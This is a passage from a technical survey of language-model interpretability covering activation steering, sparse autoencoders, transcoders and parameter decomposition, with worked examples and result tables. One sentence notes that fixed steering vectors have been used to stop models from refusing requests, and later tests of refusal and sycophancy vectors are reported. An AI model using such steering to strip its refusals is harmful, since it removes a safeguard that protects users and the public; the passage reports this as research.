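r·Δp ≈ α rᵀFJv = α Cov_p(r, Jv),

where the covariance also weights tokens by probability. A covariance is the product of two standard deviations and a correlation, so

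r·Δp ≈ α σ_p(Jv) σ_p(r) Corr_p(r, Jv).

Shafran and Geva call σ_p(Jv) the direction's capacity. It is large if a step along v changes the logits of plausible tokens by different amounts, and zero if it changes all logits equally. They call σ_p(r) the concept's responsiveness. It equals √(P(1 − P)), where P is the total probability of the listed tokens, so it peaks at P = 0.5 and approaches zero when those tokens are almost impossible or almost certain. They call the correlation the alignment, which is positive if the step favours the concept's tokens and negative if it favours others.

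For example, let "green", "blue" and "red" have probabilities of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, and let a unit step along v raise their logits by 1, 2 and 0. The probability-weighted average rise is 1.4, so "green" becomes less probable even though its logit rises. The capacity is 0.8, the responsiveness of "green" is 0.4 and the alignment is −0.25, so their product is −0.08. A step of 0.1 should therefore lower the probability of "green" from 0.2 to 0.192, and the exact result is 0.1916.

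### A matrix that measures how far the output moves

The squared capacity of a direction v is vᵀGv, where

G = JᵀFJ.

This matrix also predicts how far a step moves the whole output distribution. If p′ is the distribution after the step, then for small α the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, is

KL(p‖p′) ≈ ½α² vᵀGv.

Suppose a model has two output tokens, each with a probability of 0.5, and an activation with two entries. If the Jacobian J has the rows (2, 0) and (0, 0), only the first entry affects the logits, and G has the rows (1, 0) and (0, 0). A step of 0.2 along the first axis gives a KL divergence of ½ × 0.04 × 1 = 0.02, and the same step along the second axis gives zero. If the tokens instead have probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 and J stays the same, the top left entry of G falls to about 0.04. The step along the first axis then gives a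 divergence of only about 0.0008, because the same change in the logits changes a confident prediction less.

A direction lies in the null space of G exactly when a small step along it changes every logit by the same amount, which leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. This null space accounts for all later layers at once, including their skip connections and attention heads, unlike the null space of a single weight matrix. However, it applies only to one activation and to small steps.

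G also weights tokens by their probability, so a direction that separates two of the most likely tokens counts as sensitive even if its singular value in the unembedding is small.

The first-order estimate fails for large steps. In the two-token model with equal probabilities, the estimated increase in the first token's probability is 0.5 per unit step along the first axis. By this estimate, a step of 2 would raise the probability from 0.5 to 1.5, which is impossible. The exact value is 0.98.

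### What limits steering in four language models

Shafran and Geva studied how the factors vary in practice, using 50 concepts (including expressions of trust and geographic locations) in Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. They had GPT-4.1 mini complete neutral openings such as "The main takeaway is" with text that either did or did not express a concept. From the activations on these sentences, they computed two directions for each concept at five depths in each model. One was the difference between the mean activations on sentences with and without the concept, and the other was the weight vector of a linear probe.

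In a first check on random directions, with steps of 0.3 to 128, the KL divergence predicted by G closely matched the real one. But the output responds only weakly to most random directions, so the estimate may become inaccurate at smaller steps along the most sensitive ones.

The sensitivity was very unevenly distributed. To count the effective number of sensitive directions, they used the eigenvalues λᵢ of G, which are the squared capacities along its perpendicular axes, and computed

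(Σᵢ λᵢ)² / Σᵢ λᵢ².

Ten equal eigenvalues give a value of 10, and one large eigenvalue with the rest near zero gives about 1. The median was 23.3 in Qwen, 24.8 in Gemma, 30.1 in Mistral and 47.2 in Llama, or 0.7 to 1.2% of the residual stream's dimensions. The number rose from 8–13 in early layers to 37–97 in late ones.

The measurements show that a typical direction has little effect on the output compared with the strongest ones, but they don't support Shafran and Geva's conclusion that only this small subspace affects the output. If G had one eigenvalue of 1 and a thousand of 0.001, the formula would give about 4, although the thousand weak directions would account for half of the total sensitivity.

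Directions that detect concepts were more sensitive than random ones. The probes' directions had 38% more capacity than random directions, while the differences between class means had 90% more. This is one reason a probe's direction can detect a concept well but steer the output poorly.

The context limits how much steering along any direction can change the output, whatever method produced the direction. At strengths that kept the text mostly fluent, about 94.5% of the probability that steering added went to tokens already ranked in the top 2.5% of the vocabulary. Random directions followed the same pattern. In Gemma, the top 2.5% includes about 6,400 tokens, so steering can promote many different continuations, but it rarely produces one that the context makes very unlikely.

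Alignment depends on the context too. For each concept and context, Shafran and Geva estimated the most effective direction,

v* ∝ (G + εI)⁻¹JᵀFr,

where the small number ε keeps the inverse stable. The best directions for the same concept in different contexts were nearly perpendicular in early layers, and in most models their cosine similarity stayed below 0.2 in later ones. This alone would not matter if many directions worked equally well, so they also tested each direction in the other contexts. In early layers, it had less than 10% of the alignment of the local best direction, and in later layers at most 40%.

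The best position for an intervention can therefore differ from the most sensitive one. In the prompt "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is", the last position had the highest capacity, but the direction for "green" had an alignment of only 0.14 there. At the earlier word "green", its alignment was 0.88, and a small step raised the probability of answering "green" 3.2 times as much as it did at the last position.

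Shafran and Geva added the mean-difference directions to activations on 16,000 passages of web text and compared cases in the top and bottom quarters of each factor. Low capacity reduced the concept's gain in probability by 84%, and low responsiveness reduced it by 95%. When alignment was low, adding a direction could suppress its own concept.

Some reduction was inevitable, because the first-order effect is by definition the product of the three factors. But the experiment shows that the product remains informative for steps of a practical size. It also shows that a single weak factor is a common problem, since exactly one was low in 26 to 31% of the cases compared.

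The token lists are the crudest part of this analysis. A token counts as expressing a concept if it appears in at least one of the concept's sentences and in none of the neutral sentences, and there were only 304 neutral sentences. An ordinary word that happens to be missing from them therefore gets the same weight as a word that names the concept. Concepts such as sarcasm may have no characteristic tokens.

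### Restricting probes to sensitive directions

G does not depend on the token lists, so we can use it to choose directions without them. Shafran and Geva averaged G over many sentences and over the current and next seven output positions. They kept up to 128 of the most sensitive directions of this average and trained linear probes, which they call causal probes, that could use only those directions.

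Another language model rated the text generated with each steering method for fluency and for how clearly it expressed the concept. Causal probes scored higher than ordinary probes by a median of 118% in Gemma, 57% in Qwen, 23% in Mistral and 17% in Llama. Causal probes detected concepts with a median accuracy of 90.4%, compared with 93.8% for ordinary probes. Much of what an ordinary probe uses is therefore unnecessary for detection and unhelpful for steering.

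Ordinary probes are a weak baseline for steering, however. The difference between class means, which requires no Jacobian, often steered about as well as a causal probe. Computing the Jacobian mainly corrects a defect of ordinary probes and does not clearly improve on steering with the difference in means.

A fixed subspace helps even though the sensitive directions change with the context, because averaging over contexts identifies directions that almost never affect the output. Excluding those helps in every context. Adapting to the context can help further. When Shafran and Geva steered only a quarter of the positions, recalculating at every new token which positions would have the largest effect, the score was 44% higher on average than when they chose the positions at random. However, this selection relies on the token lists.

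### Finding the step with the least side effect

A steering step that promotes one concept usually changes other predictions too. *FishBack* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses G to find the step that changes a concept by a given amount while changing the output as little as possible.

They start with a direction β that measures the concept in the model's final activation. If M is the Jacobian from the steered layer to the final activation, then q = Mᵀβ is the direction at the steered layer along which this measurement rises fastest. The task is to minimise ½δᵀGδ over all steps δ that satisfy q·δ = ρ, where ρ is the desired change. At the minimum, Gδ must be proportional to q, which gives

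δ* = ρ G⁺q / (qᵀG⁺q),

where G⁺ is the pseudoinverse of G.

For example, let G have the rows (4, 0) and (0, 1), let q = (1, 1) and let ρ = 1. The shortest step that satisfies the condition is (0.5, 0.5), which has a predicted KL divergence of 0.625. The formula gives (0.2, 0.8), which is longer but has a predicted divergence of 0.4, because it moves mostly along the second coordinate, to which the output is less sensitive.

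The formula requires q to lie in the row space of G. If part of q were in the null space, a step along that part could raise the measured concept without affecting the output, which is the clearest case of detection without steering. Wang and colleagues add a small multiple of the identity matrix to G to keep the solution well defined, and they judge success by the output probabilities instead of the measured concept. Since G is accurate only locally, they also take many small steps and update the calculation along the way.

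They tested the method on three changes of verb form, from "run" to "runs", "running" or "ran". Each method had to raise the new form's share of the two forms' combined probability to 30, 50, 70 and 90%. They then compared the methods' side effects using off-target KL divergence, which measures how much the relative probabilities of all other tokens changed.

The baselines included contrastive activation addition (CAA), which adds a mean-difference vector; ActAdd, which also adds a fixed vector; and inference-time intervention (ITI), which adds vectors to the outputs of selected attention heads. The table shows the median ratio of each method's off-target divergence to FishBack's, so values above 1 mean FishBack had less off-target divergence. It covers four layers of GPT-2 small, but only an early and a middle layer of the larger models.

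| Method compared with FishBack | GPT-2 small | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAA | 1.42 | 2.22 | 1.77 |
| ActAdd | 6.52 | 3.50 | 2.93 |
| ITI | 2.01 | 3.08 | 3.61 |
| Same procedure without G | 1.30 | 1.79 | 2.45 |
| Best of five baselines in each case | 1.25 | 1.64 | 1.49 |

The version without G replaces it with the identity matrix, which treats the output as equally sensitive to every direction. This is the cleanest comparison, and it suggests that G accounts for a moderate part of the gain. Results also varied a lot between cases, which the medians don't show. In GPT-2 small, CAA had the smaller side effect in 31% of cases.

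About three quarters of the way through each model, at layer 24 of Llama and layer 27 of Qwen, including G no longer gave a significant gain over leaving it out. The output was more evenly sensitive to different directions there, so there was less unevenness to correct. The remaining gains depended on how the concept's direction q was spread over the axes of G, as Wang and colleagues' theory predicts.

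The off-target divergence, which is meant to measure side effects, can also be zero when steering moves probability to unrelated words. Suppose "run" has a probability of 0.4, "runs" has 0.1 and all other tokens together have 0.5. If steering lowers "run" to 0.1 and raises the other tokens to 0.8 in proportion, the share of "runs" among the two forms rises from 20% to 50%. The off-target divergence is zero, although "runs" is no more likely than before and the 0.3 that "run" lost has gone to other tokens.

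### Detecting and steering at the output layer

The relation between detecting and steering is easier to analyse at the last layer, where only the unembedding separates the activation from the logits. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) distinguishes two directions for each concept. One is the difference between the unembedding rows of paired words, such as "queen" minus "king". Its dot product with the activation is the difference between the two words' logits, so it measures the concept. The other is the direction to add to the activation to change the concept without changing others.

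Suppose the rows for "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" are (0, 0), (1, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 1). The change from male to female is (1, 0) in both languages, and the change from English to French is (1, 1) for both sexes. The direction (1, 0) therefore measures gender, but adding it to the activation also changes language, because it raises the logits of both "queen" and "roi" by 1 relative to "king". Adding (1, −1) changes only gender, since it raises "queen" by 1 relative to "king" without changing "roi" relative to "king".

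The angle between the two concepts' measuring directions has no fixed meaning either. Multiplying every unembedding row by an invertible matrix A and every activation by the inverse of Aᵀ leaves the logits unchanged but can change the angles between rows. Training depends only on the output probabilities, so it does not favour either version.

Park and colleagues therefore define a causal inner product, a replacement for the ordinary dot product under which concepts that can vary independently are perpendicular. They estimate it from the vocabulary, on the assumption that knowing one such concept for a randomly chosen word reveals little about the other. In the form that later work uses, it is

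⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀΣ⁻¹v,

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the unembedding rows. Multiplying a measuring direction by Σ⁻¹ turns it into the corresponding steering direction. In the example, Σ has the rows (0.5, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.25), and Σ⁻¹(1, 0) = (4, −4), which points along (1, −1) as required.

Like Σ, G at the output layer is a covariance matrix of the unembedding rows, but it weights each token by its current probability, while Σ weights all tokens equally. This difference matters because, as Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, steering with the causal inner product can keep the gap between two logits fixed while their probabilities change a lot, since softmax also depends on every other logit.

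Park and colleagues propose dual steering, which takes small steps δ that satisfy Gδ = εβ, where β is the probe's direction and ε is small. The matrix G converts a small change in activation into the resulting change in the average unembedding row, weighted by the tokens' probabilities, so each step changes that average by εβ. Ordinary steering adds β to the activation directly. Park and colleagues call this a type mismatch, because a probe is a way of measuring activations and not a change in activation. FishBack extends the same idea to earlier layers.

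In one test, they steered Gemma-3-4B towards third-person verbs after a sentence ending in "US taxpayers to build and". Dual steering moved probability directly from "maintain" to "maintains", while ordinary steering moved much of it to unrelated tokens such as "to" in between. Their tests measured the total probability of the paired words, so they would have detected probability moving to unrelated tokens, which the FishBack measure misses.

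Dual steering works poorly when the model's prediction is confident. If nearly all the probability is on "father" and "uncle", G describes only the difference between those two words' rows, and no step solves the equation for a change from male to female. Adding a small multiple of the identity to G fixes this by first making the distribution less concentrated. Ordinary steering also worked well in several of the tests, particularly when β was the mean difference between activations.

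Evidence that the causal inner product captures a special structure is mixed. Park and colleagues found the expected perpendicular directions in Llama 2, but *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* reports the same pattern practically everywhere, even where it should not appear. Unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular anyway.

Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026), in *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts*, tested whether the inner product helps translate concept directions from one language to another. Across 17 models and four language pairs, it did better than a plain alignment in 50.3% of cases. A version with the same eigenvalues but random axes did better than the plain alignment in 51.0%, so the axes of Σ made no measurable difference. This is evidence against using the inner product to translate concept directions, but the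 experiment did not test steering within a single language.

Other results from Acharya and colleagues partly support steering with Σ⁻¹, which favours directions along which the unembedding rows vary little. In Gemma-2-2B and two Llama models, steering along these low-variance directions disrupted the prediction of ordinary text less than steering along high-variance ones. At one steering strength in Gemma, perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose by 1.8% with low-variance directions and 4.8% with high-variance ones. But the researchers chose which strengths to highlight after seeing the results, and found no such advantage in Qwen2.5-3B or Mistral-7B.

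### How reliable fixed steering vectors are

Researchers have added fixed vectors to models' activations to make the models more truthful, change the sentiment of their text or stop them from refusing requests. Wang and colleagues summarise several audits in which the effect of such vectors varied between inputs and sometimes reversed, and the methods barely improved on simple baselines. The changes in alignment that Shafran and Geva measured would produce this pattern, since one vector can promote a concept in one context and suppress it in another.

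Even a consistent effect can mislead if the test uses multiple-choice questions. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested whether steering changes a model's judgement or only its preference for an answer label. They tested four models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, on NormBank, a dataset that labels behaviours in social situations as taboo, normal or expected.

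They computed CAA vectors from prompts in which A meant taboo, B meant normal and C meant expected. A vector that moves answers from taboo to expected might represent that change in judgement, or it might only make the letter C more likely relative to A. To distinguish these, they kept the same vectors and changed which letter stood for which answer. The table shows the average change in the log odds between the two relevant answers, after subtracting the effect of random vectors.

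| Meanings of A, B and C | Shift towards the original letter | Shift towards the original meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo, normal, expected (original) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| Taboo, expected, normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| Normal, taboo, expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| Expected, normal, taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |
| Expected, taboo, normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| Normal, expected, taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |

The last two arrangements give every letter a new meaning, so they separate the explanations most clearly. In both, the vectors still pushed the models strongly towards the original letter and slightly away from the original meaning. Someone who tested only the original arrangement would have concluded that the vectors changed the models' judgements.

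Gao and colleagues then located the part of each vector that produced the letter effect. They calculated which small changes in the activation most affect the differences between the letters' logits, and kept between 2 and 16 of the main directions. The vector's component in the subspace spanned by these directions had only 15.4% of the vector's squared length but produced 96.3% of the letter effect. The remaining component produced 1.0% of the effect and did not follow the meaning any better.

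The position where the vector was taken also mattered. Vectors from the end of the situation's description, before the model had processed the answer options, had almost no effect on which letter it chose. This suggests a risk for methods that select directions by their effect on the next token. Just before a multiple-choice answer, the next token is a letter, so the most effective directions may be those that select letters.

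Some steering vectors follow an answer's meaning rather than its label. On Social Chemistry 101, a dataset of judgements about actions, the vectors followed the meaning under all five new arrangements. On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, they followed the letter in three models and the meaning in Qwen. In a more detailed NormBank experiment that also changed the order of the options and the type of label, Qwen's vectors again followed the meaning more than the label.

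Free-form and multiple-choice tests can also give contradictory results. Gao and colleagues applied published steering vectors to two Llama 2 chat models, and judges scored the responses. The hallucination vector increased hallucination in both kinds of test. The refusal vector greatly shifted the multiple-choice answers but did not clearly increase refusals in free-form answers. The vector for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, made the models less likely to choose the sycophantic option but made their free-form answers more sycophantic.

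## Sparse autoencoder features and the directions a model computes with

Probes, mean differences and DAS all start from a concept a researcher has chosen. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead learns thousands of directions, called features, from unlabelled activations, and researchers then work out what each one represents. Many features are easy to describe, but standard SAE training ignores the weights that act on the activations, so a feature that is easy to describe may not be one the model computes with. Newer methods take later computation into account, but researchers have so far used the most direct of them to decompose only a small language model.

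### Training a sparse autoencoder

An SAE rewrites an activation h as a weighted sum of feature directions. An encoder computes one number aᵢ for each feature, and a decoder multiplies each number by the feature's direction dᵢ and adds up the results:

a = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = b_dec + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …

The dictionary usually has many more features than the activation has entries. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, used 46,080 features for the 768 entries of GPT-2 small's residual stream. Training minimises

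‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(a₁ + a₂ + …),

where each direction has length one. The first term penalises reconstruction error. The second term keeps most of the values at zero, which matters because so many directions could reconstruct the same activation in countless ways.

The method is based on superposition, the idea that a network can represent more concepts than it has dimensions if only a few occur at a time. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) confirmed that SAEs with a suitable sparsity penalty and enough features can recover the original directions almost perfectly from artificial data built this way. Those were the directions used to generate the data, and the test did not include a network that computed with them.

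Neither term of the training objective involves the later weights. Take the matrix W from the first section, with rows (1, 0, 1) and (0, 2, 0). If a reconstruction is off by (1, 0, −1), the squared error is 2, but Wh stays the same. If it is off by (0, 1, 0), the squared error is 1, but the second entry of Wh changes by 2. Training therefore penalizes the first error more, even though only the second changes Wh.

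### Features of the activations and features of the model

Braun and colleagues warned that SAEs may learn more about the structure of the dataset than about the network's computation. Researchers at Apollo Research developed this argument in 2025, distinguishing features of the activations, which describe how the activations vary, from features of the model, which the model uses in its computations.

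For example, suppose the four entries of an activation stand for red, blue, square and circle, so a red square is (1, 0, 1, 0) and a blue circle is (0, 1, 0, 1). Suppose also that later neurons read colour and shape separately. A dictionary that matches the model has one direction per entry. Each object activates two features with a value of 1, so its sparsity terms add up to 2.

An SAE can also give each of the four objects its own direction, such as (1, 0, 1, 0)/√2 for a red square. Each object then activates a single feature with a value of √2, or about 1.41. Both dictionaries have four features and reconstruct every object perfectly, but the second incurs a smaller sparsity penalty, so its training loss is lower at any penalty strength. The second dictionary has a "red square" feature even though no later neuron responds specifically to red squares.

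Limiting the dictionary size could change which features an SAE learns. Ten colours and ten shapes require 20 directions if each colour and each shape has its own feature, and 100 if each combination does, so a limit of 20 features would favour separating colour from shape. But the features learned would then depend on the size the researcher chose, and the later neurons would still have no influence on them.

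MLPs cause a different problem, because their neurons can vary along directions that don't affect the output. Suppose ten neurons together approximate x², and the down-projection has a single row that combines them into the result. Only the direction of that row affects the output, and the other nine dimensions are in the null space. The neurons still vary along some of those nine dimensions as x changes, so an SAE has to use features to represent them. The activations alone don't show which direction affects the output, but the derivative of the output with respect to the neurons does, because it equals the row of the down-projection.

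Defenders of SAEs reply that interventions can test whether the model uses a feature. Such tests can expose features that have no effect, but they are less useful for checking that a feature is the right unit. For example, adding the "red square" direction to an activation raises the colour neuron's input, just as adding "red" would. An intervention can also succeed through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use, as earlier sections showed.

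Defenders of SAEs also argue that a readable dictionary is useful even if its features differ from the ones the model uses. The features "red square" and "red circle" both affect the colour neuron, so a researcher who measures both effects can infer that the neuron responds to redness. Critics answer that the raw activations are useful in the same way, since they contain everything the model uses and have no reconstruction error. In their view, the whole task is to find the right combinations. This is a good objection to treating SAE features as the model's own parts, but a weaker one to using them to learn which concepts the activations contain, because that is hard to do from 768 raw numbers.

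### The effect of reconstruction errors on GPT-2

In 2024, Wes Gurnee tested whether SAE reconstructions preserve the information GPT-2 small uses to compute its outputs. On about two million tokens, he replaced the residual stream with either its reconstruction or a random point equally far from the original. The reconstructions changed the output probabilities 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random points, measured by KL divergence. The two changes should have been similar if the reconstruction errors were random.

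Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, repeated the experiment with a better baseline than a completely random direction. Real activations vary much more along some directions than others, and GPT-2 is more sensitive to changes along those high-variance directions. They therefore used the difference between two artificial activations, drawn from a distribution with the same mean and covariance as real ones, which removed most of the gap. In layer 6, the reconstructions changed the output about as much as the new baseline did, although the match varied considerably between layers.

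The errors are less harmful than they first seemed, but they still contain structure that the features miss. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* reports that a linear function of the original activation can predict about half of the error vector, and that larger SAEs mostly have trouble reconstructing the same contexts as smaller ones.

### Looking for features through the model's sensitivity

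A model's response to small changes in its activations might reveal its features without any dictionary. *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2* (Stefan Heimersheim and Jake Mendel, 2024) starts from the theory of superposition, in which features overlap and slightly disturb one another. A network should learn to suppress this noise, so small changes to an activation should have little effect until they exceed some threshold.

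In GPT-2 small, rotating a real activation in a random direction near the start of the model barely changed the output until the angle reached about 40 degrees. Artificial activations with the same mean and covariance had no such plateau, and the output changed as soon as they were rotated.

Moving a real activation towards another real one also ended the plateau sooner than moving it towards an artificial one, which Heimersheim and Mendel took as a sign that the model is especially sensitive to real features. But both movements subtract part of the original activation, and that subtraction has a large effect of its own. When Lee and Heimersheim used directions that did not involve the original activation, real and artificial differences had almost the same effect. Heimersheim has since become less confident in the result about sensitive directions.

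Lee and Heimersheim also moved activations along the directions of individual SAE features that were inactive in the text. These features affected the output more than completely random directions did. Features from some SAEs had more effect than the better baseline, and features from others had less. Features from SAEs with fewer active features per token had more effect. These results are weak evidence that SAEs find directions that the model is specially tuned to.

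*Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) evaluates artificial activations built from combinations of SAE features. Matching the statistics and geometry of real feature combinations made them behave more like real activations, but they still lacked the plateaus seen around real activations. GPT-2 therefore responds to some property of real activations that a list of active SAE features leaves out.

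### Readable features in untrained transformers

Heap and colleagues tested whether readable features come only from learned computation, in which case a network with random weights should have few. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, on the same models before any training, and on versions whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of similar size.

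To score the features, Heap and colleagues had Llama 3.1 70B write an explanation of each sampled feature from text that activated it. The same model then used the explanation to judge whether marked tokens in other examples activated the feature. In Pythia-6.9B, the scores for the trained and random models overlapped. The scores differed more in the smallest models. As a control, they replaced each token's starting vector with fresh noise every time the token occurred, and the scores fell to about chance.

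Random weights can preserve structure that is already in the text. Suppose an activation is x = Dz, where z lists the values of the concepts, most of them zero, and the columns of D are the concepts' directions. Any matrix W turns x into Wx = (WD)z. The directions change, but the same few concepts are active, so an SAE can still find them. Heap and colleagues also saw signs that random nonlinear layers can make activations sparser, and they leave open which effect matters more.

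In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract concepts, while features in the random models mostly responded to one or a few particular tokens in every layer. Heap and colleagues' result shows that a high average readability score is not evidence of learned computation. Because the features differed, they do not conclude that SAEs miss what a model has learned.

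Good reconstruction does not show which dictionary is right either. *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* compares SAEs that differ only in their random initialization. In a small transformer trained on modular arithmetic, the reconstruction error stopped improving by epoch 20, when the dictionaries agreed no more than random ones would. Their agreement kept rising for over 1,000 epochs and reached an average best-match cosine similarity of 0.73. Some of the disagreement between SAEs therefore comes from stopping training too early, which can't be detected from reconstruction error, the usual measure of training progress.

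### Features that respond to a word and features that produce it

Even when a feature affects the output, the text that activates it can be a poor guide to its effect. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) examined 100 features from each layer of two Gemma 2 models. They multiplied each feature's direction by the unembedding matrix to find the 20 tokens it most directly promotes, then computed two scores.

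The input score is the share of the feature's strongest activating tokens that are among those 20. The output score is the probability of the highest-ranked of the 20 tokens when the feature is greatly increased on the neutral prompt "In my experience," with a small correction for the token's rank. Features in the first half of the models' layers tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, the pattern was reversed, and few features scored high on both.

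A layer-8 feature that responds to "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. Increasing it moderately had no visible effect, and increasing it strongly made the model repeat "school". A layer-22 feature for "hair" had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and increasing it made the model write a coherent sentence about a girl's hair.

In the first example, "school" is a natural continuation of "primary", so later layers apparently use the feature as a sign that the previous word was "primary", rather than to produce the word itself. A low output score therefore means that a feature is poor at producing its own tokens, but the feature may still have other causal effects.

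Selecting features by output score improved steering. When Arad and colleagues kept only features with a score of at least 0.9, generated passages contained an average of 1.1–1.4 of the 20 tokens, up from about 0.5–0.6. This test is partly circular because the score and the success measure use the same tokens. The AxBench benchmark is more independent because another language model rates whether the text expresses the concept, reads fluently and follows the instruction. The table shows average combined ratings for Gemma-2-9B.

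| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features, unfiltered | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE features with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Difference between means | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| ReFT-r1, which learns a direction from labelled examples | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues describe the gain as two- to threefold, but they are comparing their filtered results with the benchmark's lower published scores for SAEs. In their own runs, filtering multiplied the score by 1.9 in layer 20 and 1.2 in layer 31. The filtered average also seems to leave out concepts whose only listed feature scored low, while the averages for the other methods cover every concept. The results show that some SAE features steer well, but they give less support to the claim that SAEs match the supervised methods.

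*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also finds that choosing the features whose activity correlates most strongly with a behaviour is not the best way to steer that behaviour.

### Training features on the model's output

End-to-end SAEs bring later computation into the training itself. Braun and colleagues inserted the reconstruction into GPT-2 small, ran the remaining layers with their weights fixed, and compared the output with the original. The new objective is

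KL divergence between the two outputs + λ(a₁ + a₂ + …).

The training loss has no term for reconstructing the activation, so the SAE can leave out any variation that doesn't affect the output. But the SAE might also learn features that produce the right output through a pathway the model doesn't normally use, as DAS did with planted pathways. A second version therefore adds a penalty for changing the activations in later layers. The table compares three SAEs for the residual stream before layer 6 that raise the model's loss by similar amounts.

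| Training objective | Active features per token | Features in use | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruct the activation | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| Match the output | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| Match the output and later activations | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

Standard SAEs therefore use many features to represent variation that matters little for GPT-2's predictions. The concern about pathways was also justified, because the SAE trained only on the output changed the activations in later layers much more than the standard one did. With the added penalty, the changes in the last layers were about as small as with a standard SAE.

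End-to-end features did not affect the output more strongly than standard ones, although Lee and Heimersheim had expected them to. Directions from the output-only SAE had the least effect of the three kinds. Lee and Heimersheim suggest that these features are spread more evenly over all directions, including ones to which the model is less sensitive. They also caution that SAEs with equal numbers of active features may not be fully comparable.

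Braun and colleagues ran their experiments on GPT-2 small and a tiny model trained on children's stories. Nobody knows the true features of either model, so the results show that the dictionaries need fewer features but not that those features are correct. Training the dictionaries took 2 to 3.5 times as long as training standard SAEs.

### Transcoders and attribution graphs

A transcoder describes what a layer computes as well as what it contains. It takes an MLP's input and predicts the MLP's output as a sum of a few feature directions, and its training penalises prediction error and the number or size of active features. This partly solves the problem with the ten neurons that compute x², because the transcoder predicts the MLP's output after the down-projection and so doesn't have to describe variation that the down-projection discards. A standard transcoder is still trained without regard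 to whether later layers use the MLP's output. A cross-layer transcoder lets each feature contribute to the outputs of several later MLPs.

If transcoders replace the MLPs, researchers can trace how features influence one another on a particular prompt. Suppose that one feature has value aᵢ and writes along dᵢ, and that a later feature at the same position reads along eⱼ. With the attention weights and normalisation scales held fixed, the direct contribution of the first to the second is

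aᵢ(eⱼ·dᵢ).

A feature with value 3 that writes along (1, 0) therefore adds 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 to the input of a feature that reads along (0.5, 2). An attribution graph shows the strongest of these contributions, from the input tokens through the features to the output. In 2025, Anthropic built such graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, so the method is not limited to small research models.

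The graph describes the transcoders, though, which may compute the same result differently from the model. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, consider a layer that only multiplies its input by a matrix. The correct account is that single multiplication, but a transcoder with more and more features could keep dividing the inputs into narrower groups, each with its own feature, and lower its loss every time. The colour and shape problem can arise in the same way. The graph also doesn't explain why a head attended where it did, because the attention weights are held fixed.

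### Splitting the weights into parts

Parameter decomposition starts from the weights instead of the activations. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD). APD looks for components that add up to the model's weights. Each input should require as few components as possible, and each component should be as simple as possible. A component counts as simpler when its matrices involve fewer directions.

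APD uses gradients to estimate which components matter for an input, keeps a preset number of them, and trains those to reproduce the model's output. Every component is as large as the whole model, so the method needs a lot of memory. It also works only if the preset number is close to right.

Bushnaq and colleagues fixed both problems with stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD). It splits each weight matrix into pieces of the form UVᵀ, so that

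W ≈ U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + …

Each piece reads an activation's value along V and writes along U, like one term of a singular value decomposition. But the directions don't have to be perpendicular, and there can be more pieces than the matrix has dimensions. A small network estimates each piece's importance g for the current input, from 0 to 1. SPD multiplies the piece by a random number between g and 1 and checks that the output stays the same. A penalty on g pushes it toward 0 for as many pieces as possible, which marks them as removable.

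Removing pieces by random amounts keeps SPD from overlooking pieces that cancel each other. If one piece adds 2 to an output and another subtracts 2, removing both has no effect, but removing only one does, so SPD would have to count both as important. This test is stricter than removing all the supposedly unimportant pieces at once.

Both methods have been useful in small models whose mechanisms researchers largely know. In one, a matrix stores five features in two dimensions, with a column for each feature. An input that contains only the third feature uses only the third column. Singular value decomposition cannot separate the five columns, because a matrix with two rows has at most two singular components, and most inputs use both. SPD recovered all five columns, with a cosine similarity of 1.000 and lengths within about 1% of the true values, while the columns APD recovered were about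 10% too short. When the researchers inserted an identity matrix into the middle of the model, SPD also found the two extra pieces that matrix required, and APD failed.

In a harder test, the model computes 100 functions with 50 neurons. SPD split the input matrix into 100 pieces, one per function, but kept the output matrix as a single block that every function uses. APD had split the output matrix into 100 parts. Bushnaq and colleagues believe that SPD is right, partly because its pieces match the neurons' contributions more closely. But they had been unsure beforehand how the output matrix should be split, so that part of the test is less conclusive than the recovery of the five columns.

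### Decomposing a small language model

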